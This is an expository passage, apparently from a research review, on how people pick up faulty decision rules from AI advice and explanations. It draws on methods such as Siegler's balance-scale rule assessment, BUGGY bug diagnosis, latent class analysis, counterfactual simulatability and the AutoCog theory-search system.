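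In the third experiment, with 197 people, more of the error persisted after the AI was removed. Participants who started with the AI misjudged 37% of the critical samples with it and 33% afterwards without it. Those who started alone misjudged 7%, and then 37% once they received the AI's suggestions, so practice without the AI did not protect them.

The researchers also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never diagnosed. People who had already used the AI were more likely to judge these as if most of the cells were dark, so the error had spread to cases where they had no advice to remember. In the second experiment they did this for an average of 2.9 of five samples, against 2.2 for people who had not used the AI. In the third, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

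Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the third experiment, about 81% of participants said they had noticed some, but many evidently had not learned when the AI would be wrong.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the procedure in three more experiments, with 175, 198 and 243 people. Some participants read a warning before they began. In the second experiment, they were warned only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the AI was gone, people who had read the warning misjudged 13% to 14% of the critical samples, while those who had not misjudged 24% to 31%. The error rate did not fall significantly in either group when the AI was removed. The warning made no detectable difference to how people judged the evenly balanced samples. The third experiment added a group that never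 had the AI, and even warned participants made more errors than this group.

Glickman and Sharot report in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves in several kinds of task. Vicente and Matute cite a case study from practice in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

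### Other reasons for doing badly alone

A lower score once an AI is gone does not by itself show that people learned a wrong rule from it, because the interpretation depends on what the score is compared with. Spitzer and colleagues emphasize the drop between the main stage and the final test, which was 22.7 points for people who had read incorrect explanations. But the drop was 22.5 points for people who had seen only the AI's answers, and 9.6 points for people who never had the AI. Most of the drop therefore comes from losing correct answers that had been on the screen. The better comparison is with people who judged the same items without ever having the AI, and the readers of incorrect explanations scored higher than that group.

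Even people who score lower than those who never had the AI could be doing so for other reasons. They might have forgotten what they knew, stopped making an effort or lost confidence in their own judgement. The tissue experiments can be used to check, because they record which samples people got wrong as well as how many.

Forgetting is the easiest to rule out. Someone who had forgotten that the majority colour decides the diagnosis would make mistakes on all kinds of samples. In the second 2023 experiment, once the AI was gone, people who had used it misjudged no more than 2% of any other kind of sample with a clear majority.

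Low effort explains the errors poorly for a similar reason. A sample with 60% dark cells is as close to an even split as one with 40%, so a careless person should misjudge both about equally often. People who had used the AI misjudged 18% of the samples with 40% dark cells and 2% of those with 60%, as one would expect if they had moved the dividing line. Vicente and Matute consider a subtler version, in which people who have relied on an AI need time to return to careful judgement. Their errors should then decline with practice, but in the third experiment they did not decline significantly over 40 samples without the AI.

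Lost confidence is harder to exclude. If people who doubted themselves had guessed on difficult samples, they would have made errors in both directions, which did not happen. But they might instead have remembered the AI's answers on similar samples and followed them. Their answers would then look much like those of people who had adopted a new dividing line. The evenly balanced samples don't distinguish the two explanations, because they resemble the samples the AI got wrong. The researchers did not ask participants how sure they were of each answer, and a general question about ability might not help much, since Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned.

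None of these experiments shows how long a rule lasts. Each unaided test came in the same session as the AI's help, and the whole architecture study took about 15 minutes. A wrong rule could fade by the next day or become harder to unlearn with months of use.

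## Inferring a person's rule from the pattern of answers

The tissue experiments recorded which samples people got wrong, which made it possible to tell a shifted dividing line from carelessness. Psychologists and education researchers had already turned this idea into a method, mostly by studying how children learn physics and arithmetic.

The method depends on finding *separating items*, which are items on which the candidate rules give different answers. Suppose someone trusts a well-spelt phishing page that has a padlock. They might be going by the padlock or by the spelling, and more pages like it wouldn't show which. A badly spelt page with a padlock would help, because someone who goes by the padlock will trust it and someone who goes by the spelling won't. A separating item differs from a conflict item, on which the taught rule gives the wrong answer, because it may distinguish between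 two rules that are both faulty.

### Siegler's balance scale

In work published in 1976 and 1981, the psychologist Robert Siegler studied how children predict the movement of a balance scale. The scale has pegs at equal distances along both arms, and the experimenter stacks identical weights on one peg on each side while a pin holds the beam still. The child predicts which side, if either, would go down if someone removed the pin. Usually the child isn't shown or told the right answer.

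Siegler first interviewed children about how they solved such problems, then designed problems that would reveal their rules from the answers alone. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, describe the four rules:

- **Rule I:** Compare only the number of weights. The side with more goes down, and equal numbers balance.
- **Rule II:** Do the same, but if the numbers are equal, choose the side whose weights are farther from the centre.
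- **Rule III:** Always consider both weight and distance, and guess when they point to different sides.
- **Rule IV:** Multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products. This rule is correct.

The table shows Siegler's six types of problem, each with an invented example. "3 at 2" means three weights on the second peg from the centre.

| Problem type | Left | Right | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
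|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 2 at 3 | 2 at 3 | balance | balance | balance | balance |
| Weight | 3 at 2 | 2 at 2 | left | left | left | left |
| Distance | 2 at 3 | 2 at 2 | balance (wrong) | left | left | left |
| Conflict-weight | 3 at 2 | 1 at 5 | left | left | guess | left |
| Conflict-distance | 5 at 1 | 2 at 3 | left (wrong) | left (wrong) | guess | right |
| Conflict-balance | 4 at 1 | 2 at 2 | left (wrong) | left (wrong) | guess | balance |

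Siegler's "conflict" means only that weight and distance point to different sides. A conflict-weight problem is still an agreement item for someone using Rule I, because the rule gives the correct answer.

Balance and weight problems don't separate any of the rules, but they show whether a child has understood the task. Distance problems separate Rule I from the other three. Conflict-distance and conflict-balance problems separate Rule IV from Rules I and II. A child who uses Rule III gives scattered answers on all three conflict types.

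On conflict-weight problems, a child with a simple rule can outscore a more advanced one. Children who use Rule I or II get these problems right because they ignore distance, which here would suggest the wrong side. A child using Rule III knows that distance matters but not how to combine it with weight, and so guesses. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) puts the expected success rate for this child at 33%. A teacher who used only conflict-weight problems would conclude that the more advanced child had fallen behind.

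Total scores can also mislead. On a test with four problems of each type, a child using Rule I would get 12 of 24 right and a child using Rule IV would get all 24. A child using Rule II would get 16, and a child using Rule III would also get 16 on average, from 12 simple problems and four correct guesses. We therefore can't use the total to distinguish a child who ignores distance whenever the weights differ from one who knows distance always matters.

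### Arithmetic faults written as programs

In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) describe a pupil whose teacher believed for much of the school year that he made arithmetic mistakes at random. Asked to add 2,975 and 1,828, he wrote 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column added up to a two-digit number, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other. The units came to 13 and the hundreds to 17, so he wrote 1 for each. The sum was part of a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the final answer, assumed that he had trouble with word problems too.

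John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a computer system, BUGGY, to diagnose faults like this. It represents a skill such as subtraction as a set of small procedures that call one another. Replacing one procedure with a faulty version produces a *bug*, a complete program that makes the same kind of mistake on every problem where the faulty step matters. They used the system to diagnose about 1,300 pupils from a database of 20,000 test items.

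A diagnosis has to predict what a pupil writes, as well as which answers are wrong. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say that a pupil has a bug only if it predicts the actual digits the pupil writes across an entire test, which makes a chance match very unlikely.

Two pupils may subtract wrongly in different ways. One always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top, as in Ben-Zeev's example 63 − 29 = 46. The other adds ten to the top digit when necessary but forgets to take one from the next column.

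| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Forgets to reduce the next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 62 − 27 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 44 |

The first problem requires no borrowing, so both pupils get it right. Both give the same wrong answer to the second, so a teacher can't tell from it what causes each pupil's error. The first pupil works out 7 − 2 = 5 in the units column and the second 12 − 7 = 5, and both then write 4 in the tens column. On the third problem, the first pupil gets 9 − 3 = 6 in the units column and the second gets 13 − 9 = 4, so their answers differ. Both answers are wrong, so a teacher who marked the problem only right or wrong would miss this difference.

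Because each bug is a program, a computer can make this comparison for any number of bugs and problems. Brown and Burton used their system to generate diagnostic tests and to judge how well an existing exam could diagnose pupils. A computer can choose the next problem by taking every bug that still fits a pupil's answers, running it on many possible problems, and looking for a problem on which the bugs give as many different answers as possible. It can judge an exam by looking for bugs that give the same answer to every problem, since the exam cannot distinguish them. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues, in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, describe BUGGY as an adaptive testing system.

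Doing this by hand would soon become impractical. A 1981 list contained 110 basic subtraction faults, which can form 5,995 different pairs.

Some pupils borrow in every column of a subtraction problem, whether or not they need to, a fault that closely resembles a rule learned from explanations. Brown and VanLehn quote Young and O'Shea's suggestion that these pupils may have seen a series of examples that all required borrowing. A test made up of similar examples would not expose the fault.

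### How strongly the answers favour one rule

People make slips as well as systematic errors, so an investigator cannot expect every answer to fit the person's rule. *Observations about the application of artificial intelligence research to education* praises the emphasis on bugs but calls the deterministic view of behaviour behind that emphasis romantic and too optimistic, because psychologists have long used probabilistic models. Probability also lets an investigator say how strongly a set of answers supports one rule over another.

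Suppose that two rules give opposite answers on each of eight separating items, and that people follow their rule 90% of the time and slip on the other 10%. Someone gives seven answers that fit rule 1 and one that fits rule 2. If that person uses rule 1, the probability of these answers is 0.9⁷ × 0.1. If the person uses rule 2, it is 0.1⁷ × 0.9. The ratio is

(0.9⁷ × 0.1) / (0.1⁷ × 0.9) = 9⁶ = 531,441

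The answers therefore favour rule 1 by 531,441 to 1. Each answer multiplies the odds by nine if it fits rule 1 and divides them by nine if it fits rule 2.

Items on which the rules agree don't help tell which rule a person is using. The person's answer has a probability of 0.9 under either rule if it is the one both rules predict, and 0.1 under either if it isn't, so the odds stay the same however many such items there are. These items could still help check whether 10% is a realistic slip rate.

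We can multiply the probabilities only if slips are independent given the person's rule, meaning that a slip on one item doesn't change the chance of a slip on another. Similar items can violate this condition. If all eight are phishing messages supposedly from the same bank, a person who distrusts that bank may reject them for a reason unrelated to either rule. Eight near-copies may provide little more evidence than a single item, which gives odds of only 9 to 1.

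The ratio also depends on the slip rate. The same answers would favour rule 1 by 4,096 to 1 if the slip rate were 20%, and by about 47 million to 1 if it were 5%.

More importantly, the ratio compares only two rules. Someone tossing a coin would produce this sequence of eight answers with probability 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, compared with 0.048 for someone using rule 1. The sequence is therefore only about 12 times as likely under rule 1 as under coin-tossing. A third rule that predicted all eight answers, including the one rule 1 misses, would make the sequence 9 times as likely as rule 1 does. Even if the person did use rule 1, the answers don't show where they learned it. Finding that out requires a comparison with people who never saw the explanations.

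Experiments on AI explanations rarely give each person enough separating items for this calculation. In the text-detection experiment, if the hints pointed the wrong way on one post in seven, a participant judging about 11 posts would have seen at most one or two on which the polish rule and the hint rule disagreed. One such post could produce odds of 9 to 1 for one rule over the other, and two could produce odds of 81 to 1, but these odds ignore the possibility that the participant used neither rule.

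### Letting the answers define the groups

When each person answers only a few separating items, researchers can use latent class analysis to look for patterns across many people. This analysis also addresses a weakness in Siegler's method.

Siegler matched each child to the rule that best predicted the child's answers and allowed some mismatches. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, objected that the limit on mismatches was arbitrary. If the limit were four, a child with four mismatches would count as using a rule and a child with five would not, though their behaviour was almost the same. Hofman and colleagues add that a list of rules fixed in advance can cause researchers to overlook other rules.

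Latent class analysis assumes that people belong to groups that nobody can observe directly, and that everyone in a group has the same probability of giving each answer to an item. To find the probability of a whole set of answers, the model multiplies the probabilities of the individual answers within each group, weights the result by the group's share of the population, and adds the groups together:

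P(answers) = Σ P(group) × Π P(answer to item | group)

Σ denotes a sum over the groups and Π a product over the items. Multiplying requires the same independence assumption as before, but now within each group.

A computer estimates from the data the size of each group and how likely its members are to give each answer. The researchers repeat this with different numbers of groups and choose the number that fits best after a penalty for complexity. They interpret the groups only after this step. For example, if a group's members usually get conflict-weight problems right and distance problems wrong, they are probably using Rule I. The researchers can also use the model to calculate how likely a particular person is to belong to each group.

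Researchers no longer need to set a cut-off for mistakes, because the answer probabilities account for them. According to Hofman and colleagues, Siegler's method amounts to a restricted version of this model in which researchers fix the probabilities beforehand.

Jansen and van der Maas applied the method to 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found groups that corresponded to rules, some of which differed from Siegler's. None of the groups used the correct rule, and the rules of pupils in transition were hard to identify. *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002) extended the work to 905 participants aged 5 to 19 and found that people of different ages used different rules, some consistently and some not.

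Hofman and colleagues later reanalysed paper-and-pencil tests from 779 participants and found nine groups. Six had clear interpretations, including Rules I, II and IV. On average, the model gave people in the Rule I group a 95% probability of belonging there, but gave those in the other five interpretable groups only 65% to 77%. Answers in the remaining three groups varied too much for the researchers to reliably assign them rules.

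Their second dataset came from Math Garden, an online learning environment where children had 20 seconds per problem, learned at once whether they were right, and won or lost rewards. The researchers analysed answers from 566 children and found four groups, none of which matched a known rule. Most children seemed to weigh the two features together, and were right more often when the products on the two sides differed by a lot. The researchers suspect that the time pressure, feedback and rewards encouraged children to answer differently. But the two samples also differed in age and practice, and the study did not isolate a cause.

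People using AI advice may follow a rule when they have time to think but something less definite when they are hurried. An investigator should therefore test them under conditions like those in which they'll make decisions.

Small samples are another limitation. Hofman and colleagues cite a simulation in which the method correctly recovered the number of groups but estimated the answer probabilities imprecisely for groups of about 20 people. Many experiments on AI explanations have only a few dozen people per condition, so a rule used by a minority would be hard to describe accurately.

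### When the right rule is not on the list

Every method so far can mislead when a person uses a rule nobody has considered. *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* (Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues, 1989) examined this criticism of Siegler's method with high-school students. Siegler's list omits the rule of adding weight and distance instead of multiplying them. On the three conflict problems in the table above, a student who adds would answer "right", "left" and "left", all wrong. An investigator choosing among only Siegler's four rules might mistake this for the guessing of Rule III. On other problems, the same student looks like an expert. If the left side has 4 weights at distance 2 and the right side has 2 weights at distance 3, the sums are 6 and 5 and the products are 8 and 6, so adding and multiplying both give "left".

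Jansen and colleagues count the addition rule as one form of a "compensation rule" that is among the most common rules in children aged 11 and older. Once researchers knew about the addition rule, they could add problems that distinguish it from Rules III and IV.

BUGGY had the same weakness. Brown and VanLehn acknowledge that it explained errors only as combinations of bugs already on its list. To find missing bugs, they ran BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, on thousands of tests, examined by hand the errors that no listed bug explained, and added any new bugs they found. By 1980 they were finding only a few new ones.

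Later software reduces the need for a hand-written list. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Andersen, Cho and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that infers how pupils have wrongly combined basic skills. When tested on data from about 300 pupils, the system reproduced 86% of the answers that contained clear systematic mistakes.

Latent class analysis can also reveal unexpected patterns. When Jansen and colleagues retested children after two weeks, a small group got distance and conflict-distance problems right but nearly always got the conflict-weight problem wrong. This suggests that they had started to go by distance and ignore weight. The pattern had not appeared in the earlier tests.

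Researchers may find a group without being able to explain its answers. *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding* divided children into five groups. Two of them, with 36% of the children, matched no proposed strategy. The larger of the two, with 22% of the children, answered about 61% of the problems correctly, so its members were doing better than guessing.

Investigators studying a new AI explainer start without a list of candidate rules like Siegler's or Brown and Burton's. They have to get candidates from sources such as the explanations themselves or a program that searches for theories. Leaving some answers unclassified is safer than assigning every person the nearest rule.

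### People who mix or switch rules

A person who uses rule 1 on four separating items and rule 2 on the other four produces odds of 1 to 1, and someone who guesses could easily do the same. The number of answers that fit each rule does not distinguish the person who switches rules from the one who guesses, but the order or the kind of item might.

Researchers have found such mixing in both fields. Jansen and colleagues report that some children alternate between Rules II and III. They suggest that the difference is a matter of degree, since children using either rule notice distance but those using Rule II act on it less often. In arithmetic, Scott (1995) notes that models that assign each pupil one bug had failed to explain how unstable individual bugs are. When a pupil has several bugs, they can also mask one another.

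VanLehn explained some of the switching in a 1990 work quoted in *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*. A pupil may have a stable procedure with a step missing. On problems that need the step, the pupil gets stuck and improvises in different ways, so the visible bug changes even though the same step is missing. An investigator who knew which step was missing could predict which problems would cause trouble without knowing the exact wrong answer.

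A simple way to check whether someone used one rule throughout a test is to compare its two halves. If the answers fit the same rule in both halves, a single rule is a reasonable description. If not, the person may have switched rules partway through, and the investigator can examine whether the switch followed a particular item.

The test may cause a child to switch rules, because the problems that best reveal whether a child ignores distance can also draw the child's attention to it. Jansen and colleagues studied 420 children aged 6 to 10 and gave some of them a series of distance problems in which the difference in distance grew from one problem to the next. They estimated that 46% of the children who had started with Rule I then moved to Rule II, even without being shown the correct answers. With a control series and no feedback, only 6% did.

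The same could happen with AI explanations. A person who has never questioned the padlock might start to after seeing several suspicious pages that have one. An investigator could give each person only a few separating items and spread the rest over other people, but would then learn less about each person.

### Memory that looks like a rule

People can also give answers that fit a rule by remembering similar items, and the tissue experiments did not rule this out. On ordinary web pages, someone who judges each new page by the most similar page they remember will give the same answers as someone who follows the padlock rule.

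A computer model can give rule-like answers without using explicit rules. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland simulated the balance-scale task with a network that learns by gradually changing its connection strengths. The network moved from answers typical of Rule I to those typical of Rule II, and accounted for nearly all the data on children making this transition, although a few children changed more abruptly than the network. Schapiro and McClelland also object that latent class analysis assumes distinct groups from the start, and that its results can depend on the constraints researchers choose.

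The method does not always find rules. When Jansen and van der Maas applied it to simulated answers from an earlier network of this kind, the models did not fit.

Graded knowledge and a strict rule also lead to different predictions on some problems. In one problem, 5 weights at distance 1 are set against 2 weights at distance 3, giving products of 5 and 6. In another, 2 weights at distance 1 are set against 1 weight at distance 6, giving products of 2 and 6. Someone who strictly follows Rule II gets both wrong. Someone with a weak sense that distance matters is more likely to get the second one right, because the lighter side is so much farther out. Hofman and colleagues found this pattern on some conflict-distance problems, even among participants whose answers otherwise resembled Rule I or II. A search for failing items that assumed a strict rule would overestimate how often these people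 fail when the difference in distance is large.

An investigator can test whether a person is following a rule or relying on memory by using an item that has the cue but otherwise resembles a remembered item with the opposite answer. For the padlock rule, the item could be a close copy of a scam page the person saw during training, now with a valid certificate. A person who follows the rule will trust the page, while someone who relies on similarity will probably remember the scam and reject it. Some people may do both, and Hofman and colleagues note that models combining rules with similarity have become the norm in research on how people learn categories.

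## Inferring the rule from explanations, self-reports and simulated readers

Investigators without a list of candidate rules can find some by asking recipients how they decide, working out what the explanations imply about other cases, or having a language model write rules as programs and comparing the programs' answers with people's. These methods only suggest rules. To find out whether people follow a suggested rule, investigators still need people's answers to separating items and the likelihood calculation described above.

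### Asking people how they decide

People can name a cue that the investigator never considered. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question and give a short reason for the prediction. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

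The reasons people give often show which part of an explanation they used, which a score would not. One volunteer read that American lunch programmes serve eligible students and concluded that few students are guaranteed lunch at school. Another read a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use the police example to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

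But the rule people report can differ from the one they follow. Workers in the teaching experiment often failed to act on correct lessons they had written down, and people in the architecture experiment could still recognise styles they described poorly.

A language model's explanation of its choice can be plausible but wrong, and researchers can check it by running the same prompt many times and changing one thing. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

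Investigators can't rerun a person in this way, but they can give different people versions of an item that differ in one feature. The Google researchers did this by randomly assigning people to see a web shop with or without the padlock.

### The flip question

A more specific question leaves less room for vague answers. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a "flip" question: what change in the evidence would change the answer it supports?

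Suppose someone claims that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial in which trained athletes did better with the drink. An AI assistant correctly responds that this evidence is insufficient. A person who has to give only a verdict can copy the assistant's. The flip question instead offers four changes to the trial, each of which leaves its findings as they were:

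- The participants were adults who don't exercise regularly.
- The participants were younger trained athletes.
- The trial lasted ten weeks instead of eight.
- The researchers measured performance on a cycling test instead of a running test.

Only a trial in adults who don't exercise regularly would change the verdict. People who have learned to look at who took part, but not to compare them with the people in the claim, would choose the option about younger athletes. The assistant's verdict doesn't contain the answer, so a person has to apply the rule or guess. A guess is right one time in four, so an investigator would need to ask several such questions.

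Trattner designed the question to test whether people apply a correct rule. An investigator looking for a taught rule could instead ask which change would alter the person's own answer. For example, someone who trusts a page with a padlock could be asked to choose between removing the padlock, adding spelling mistakes and changing the logo. The choice is still a self-report, and the options could draw attention to a cue the person had never used. The investigator should therefore show the altered pages to other recipients and see whether their answers change.

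Trattner's theory is that people learn a rule mainly by checking evidence against it themselves, and that they learn the same amount from each check, whatever prompted it. Practice with flip questions should therefore help people judge claims alone later, even if the assistant they practised with was always right. So far, Trattner has only simulated the theory, not tested it on people. The theory also doesn't yet explain how people recognise which rule applies to an unfamiliar claim. Someone could answer every flip question correctly and still not think of the rule when nobody asks about it.

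### What an explanation implies about other cases

Investigators can also start from the explanations. The three candidate rules for the text-detection experiment came from reading its hints. Language-model researchers have a more systematic procedure based on *counterfactual simulatability*, the extent to which an explanation of one answer lets a reader correctly predict the model's answers to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure it for explanations in ordinary language, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*

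*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a model that answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would infer that the model would also answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

Chen and colleagues use two measures. Both leave out questions for which the explanation implies no answer, such as whether eagles fly.

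precision = share of the remaining questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

An explanation about all aquatic animals applies to more varied questions than one about dolphins' tails, so it would usually have higher generality. It also covers more cases where a false rule can fail.

Precision measures whether readers can predict the model's answer, not whether that answer is true. The model's answers in this table are invented to show the difference.

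| Question | Reader's prediction | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sharks swim? | yes | yes | yes |
| Do trout swim? | yes | yes | yes |
| Do starfish swim? | yes | yes | no |
| Do corals swim? | yes | no | no |

The reader correctly predicts three of the model's four answers, so precision is 75%. But a recipient who adopts the rule would answer only two of the four questions correctly. Starfish and corals are both conflict items for that rule, yet the starfish question raises precision because the model makes the same mistake as the reader. If a better model correctly answered "no" for starfish, precision would fall to 50%, even with the same explanation and the same suggested rule.

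An investigator looking for a taught rule can therefore keep the first part of the procedure, in which readers infer answers to new questions, but should compare those answers with the correct ones.

Another limitation is that the procedure shows what follows from taking an explanation literally, which real recipients may not do. Chen and colleagues found that people disagreed about what an explanation implied. For example, some annotators thought an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others didn't. To reduce such disagreement, the researchers told annotators to judge what the explanation logically implied, and to use their own knowledge only where the explanation left something out. A real recipient who knows that starfish crawl might instead ignore the claim about aquatic animals.

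### What human and model readers have shown

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using other questions that language models had written. On yes/no questions about facts, precision was about 80%. It did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so convincing explanations were no better a guide to the model's other answers than unconvincing ones.

Limpijankit and colleagues extended the method to longer outputs. They broke GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into small pieces of information and had people check whether the pieces expected in a new output appeared there. For news summaries, 81% to 89% appeared, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 51% and 59% for medical advice. The explanations of summaries gave general policies, such as including the key event, while those of medical advice depended on one patient's symptoms. A taught rule may be easier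 to infer from an explanation that states a policy than from one about a single case.

These studies asked people what an explanation implied, while Hong and Roth measured whether explanations helped people predict GPT-4's answers. Their volunteers predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Every volunteer saw the explanations in the second phase, so practice may also have contributed to these changes.

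Language models used in place of the volunteers appeared to benefit far more. Across a wider set of explanations, the average gain was about 31 percentage points for the weaker of two models and 15 for the stronger, which already predicted better without explanations. On the questions that people also answered, the model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time.

For a yes/no question, 60% is very little agreement. If people are right 63% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time (an invented figure) and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.63 × 0.80 + 0.37 × 0.20, or about 58%, of the questions. A model could thus nearly reach the reported level of agreement without making any of the mistakes typical of people, which are the ones an investigator needs it to reproduce.

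Simulated readers can also improve without learning how a model decides. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning about another question on the same passage increased exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points. Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points, and fluent rewrites of the most influential part of the passage added about 2. But one model's reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 to predictions of the others', so much of the gain came from information about the passage.

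A simulated reader might ignore the explanation, for instance because it can answer without it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as readers can do this. Swapping in an explanation that supports the opposite answer is one way to check. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, as it should if the predictions depend on the explanation.

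Another safeguard is to compare readers trained on explanations with one trained without them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate reader on each type of explanation and one on none, then subtracts the accuracy of the reader trained without explanations from that of each of the others. The difference estimates how much each type of explanation improves a reader's predictions. The paper treats this as an approximation of how useful an explanation is to people, but Hong and Roth's results suggest that researchers should check the approximation for each task.

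### Which simulated reader to use

The same explanation can help one simulated reader and mislead another. Karvonen and colleagues reported a clear case in August 2026. They built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt to see what changes it, and writes up the cause. They used the system's findings to train two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour. Five simulated readers, ranging from the small model Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular prompt edits would change that behaviour.

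The explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of the readers. Those from the trained models helped the weakest readers but made the strongest less accurate than they were with no explanation. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the explanations being confident and specific but often wrong. Strong readers could already predict well from the conversation, so they had more accuracy to lose by believing a bad explanation. The researchers note that the measure can also underrate a largely correct explanation, because a weak reader may fail to use it.

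A developer who tested these explanations only on a weak reader would conclude that training had improved them, and one who used only a strong reader would conclude the opposite. Neither result would show how people would respond. People also don't fit neatly on a scale from weak to strong. For example, someone may know nothing about web certificates but recognise at once that a message doesn't sound like their bank.

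The best choice is therefore the simulated reader whose answers change as recipients' answers do, even if another is more accurate. To find it, an investigator could collect decisions from people with and without the explanations, then compare several simulated readers on the same items. This step is important because the model that posed as a participant in the text-detection study was right far more often than people were. Separating items are especially important because, on ordinary items, a simulated reader that knows the right answer will usually agree with a person who follows a faulty rule.

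Once a simulated reader has passed this test, an investigator can easily give it thousands of items and look for a cue that predicts its answers. That cue is only a candidate, because the simulated reader may respond to unusual items in ways that people don't.

### AutoCog's search for theories of choice

A language model can also propose rules directly from people's decisions. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that does this and runs its own experiments.

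Participants judged which of two invented products was better. Several experts had rated each product 0 or 1, and participants could see how accurate each expert was, for example 95%. Psychologists already had theories of how people make such choices. Under *take-the-best*, people follow the most accurate expert who rates the products differently. Under the *weighted-additive* rule, they weight each rating by the expert's accuracy and add up the results for each product. Under *tallying*, they count each product's positive ratings.

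AutoCog writes each theory as a description in words and a program that gives the probability of each choice. It begins with two theories supplied by researchers and repeats four steps:

1. **Design experiments.** For each theory, a language model proposes product pairs on which that theory should predict choices better than its rival, and a statistic to measure the difference. The system simulates both theories to check that 25 participants would be enough to tell them apart. If no proposal passes after several attempts, it uses the last one.
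2. **Collect decisions.** The system recruits 25 people online for each of the two experiments.
3. **Compare the theories.** It simulates participants who follow each theory and compares their results with those of real participants in all the experiments so far. The language model interprets the differences and recommends how to revise the weaker theory.
4. **Revise the weaker theory.** The language model rewrites the program, or both the program and the description. The system tests each revision against all the earlier results and keeps the best one.

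The product pairs in step 1 are separating items chosen by a machine, and such items made a considerable difference in simulations. With designed experiments, AutoCog recovered a habit of repeating the same choice in all three runs and a strategy called take-the-worst in two of three. It recovered neither in any run when the experiments were randomly generated.

In its first test on people, AutoCog started with take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule and completed five cycles, running ten studies with 250 participants in total. The researchers measured a theory's error as the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people who chose each option. The best theory's error fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth. The square roots of these errors show that a typical prediction was off by about 30 percentage points at first and 10 at the end.

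These figures come from the same ten studies that guided the search, so they make the final theory look somewhat better than it is. On data from an older experiment that AutoCog had not used, the theory's error was 0.0377, compared with 0.0537 for the best of the three older theories.

In the winning theory, which AutoCog found, people weight each expert by the expert's accuracy raised to a power that varies from person to person. This one formula covers three theories, depending on the power. If two experts are 90% and 60% accurate, a power of 0 makes them count equally, as in tallying. With a power of 1, the better expert counts 1.5 times as much, as in the weighted-additive rule. With a power of 10, the better expert counts about 58 times as much, which is close to take-the-best.

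A second run of the same size used ratings on a longer scale and led to a theory that a one-point advantage matters more between low ratings than between high ones. The researchers then tested the theory's predictions on 150 new people. As predicted, participants chose the option with the low-range advantage more often (58.2% of the time). Another test, which moved the same ratings up the scale, gave a much weaker result.

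### Rules that rest on one cue

AutoCog did less well at recovering rules that use only one cue, which matter especially here. The researchers simulated people who followed various unusual strategies and checked whether the system could recover them. After five cycles, the error was 0.003 for alternating between the two options and 0.005 for repeating the same one. For simulated people who used only one cue, the researchers report an error of 0.1412, equivalent to a typical miss of about 38 percentage points. They ran up to 20 cycles to find theories that behaved more like this strategy and the strategy of going against the majority.

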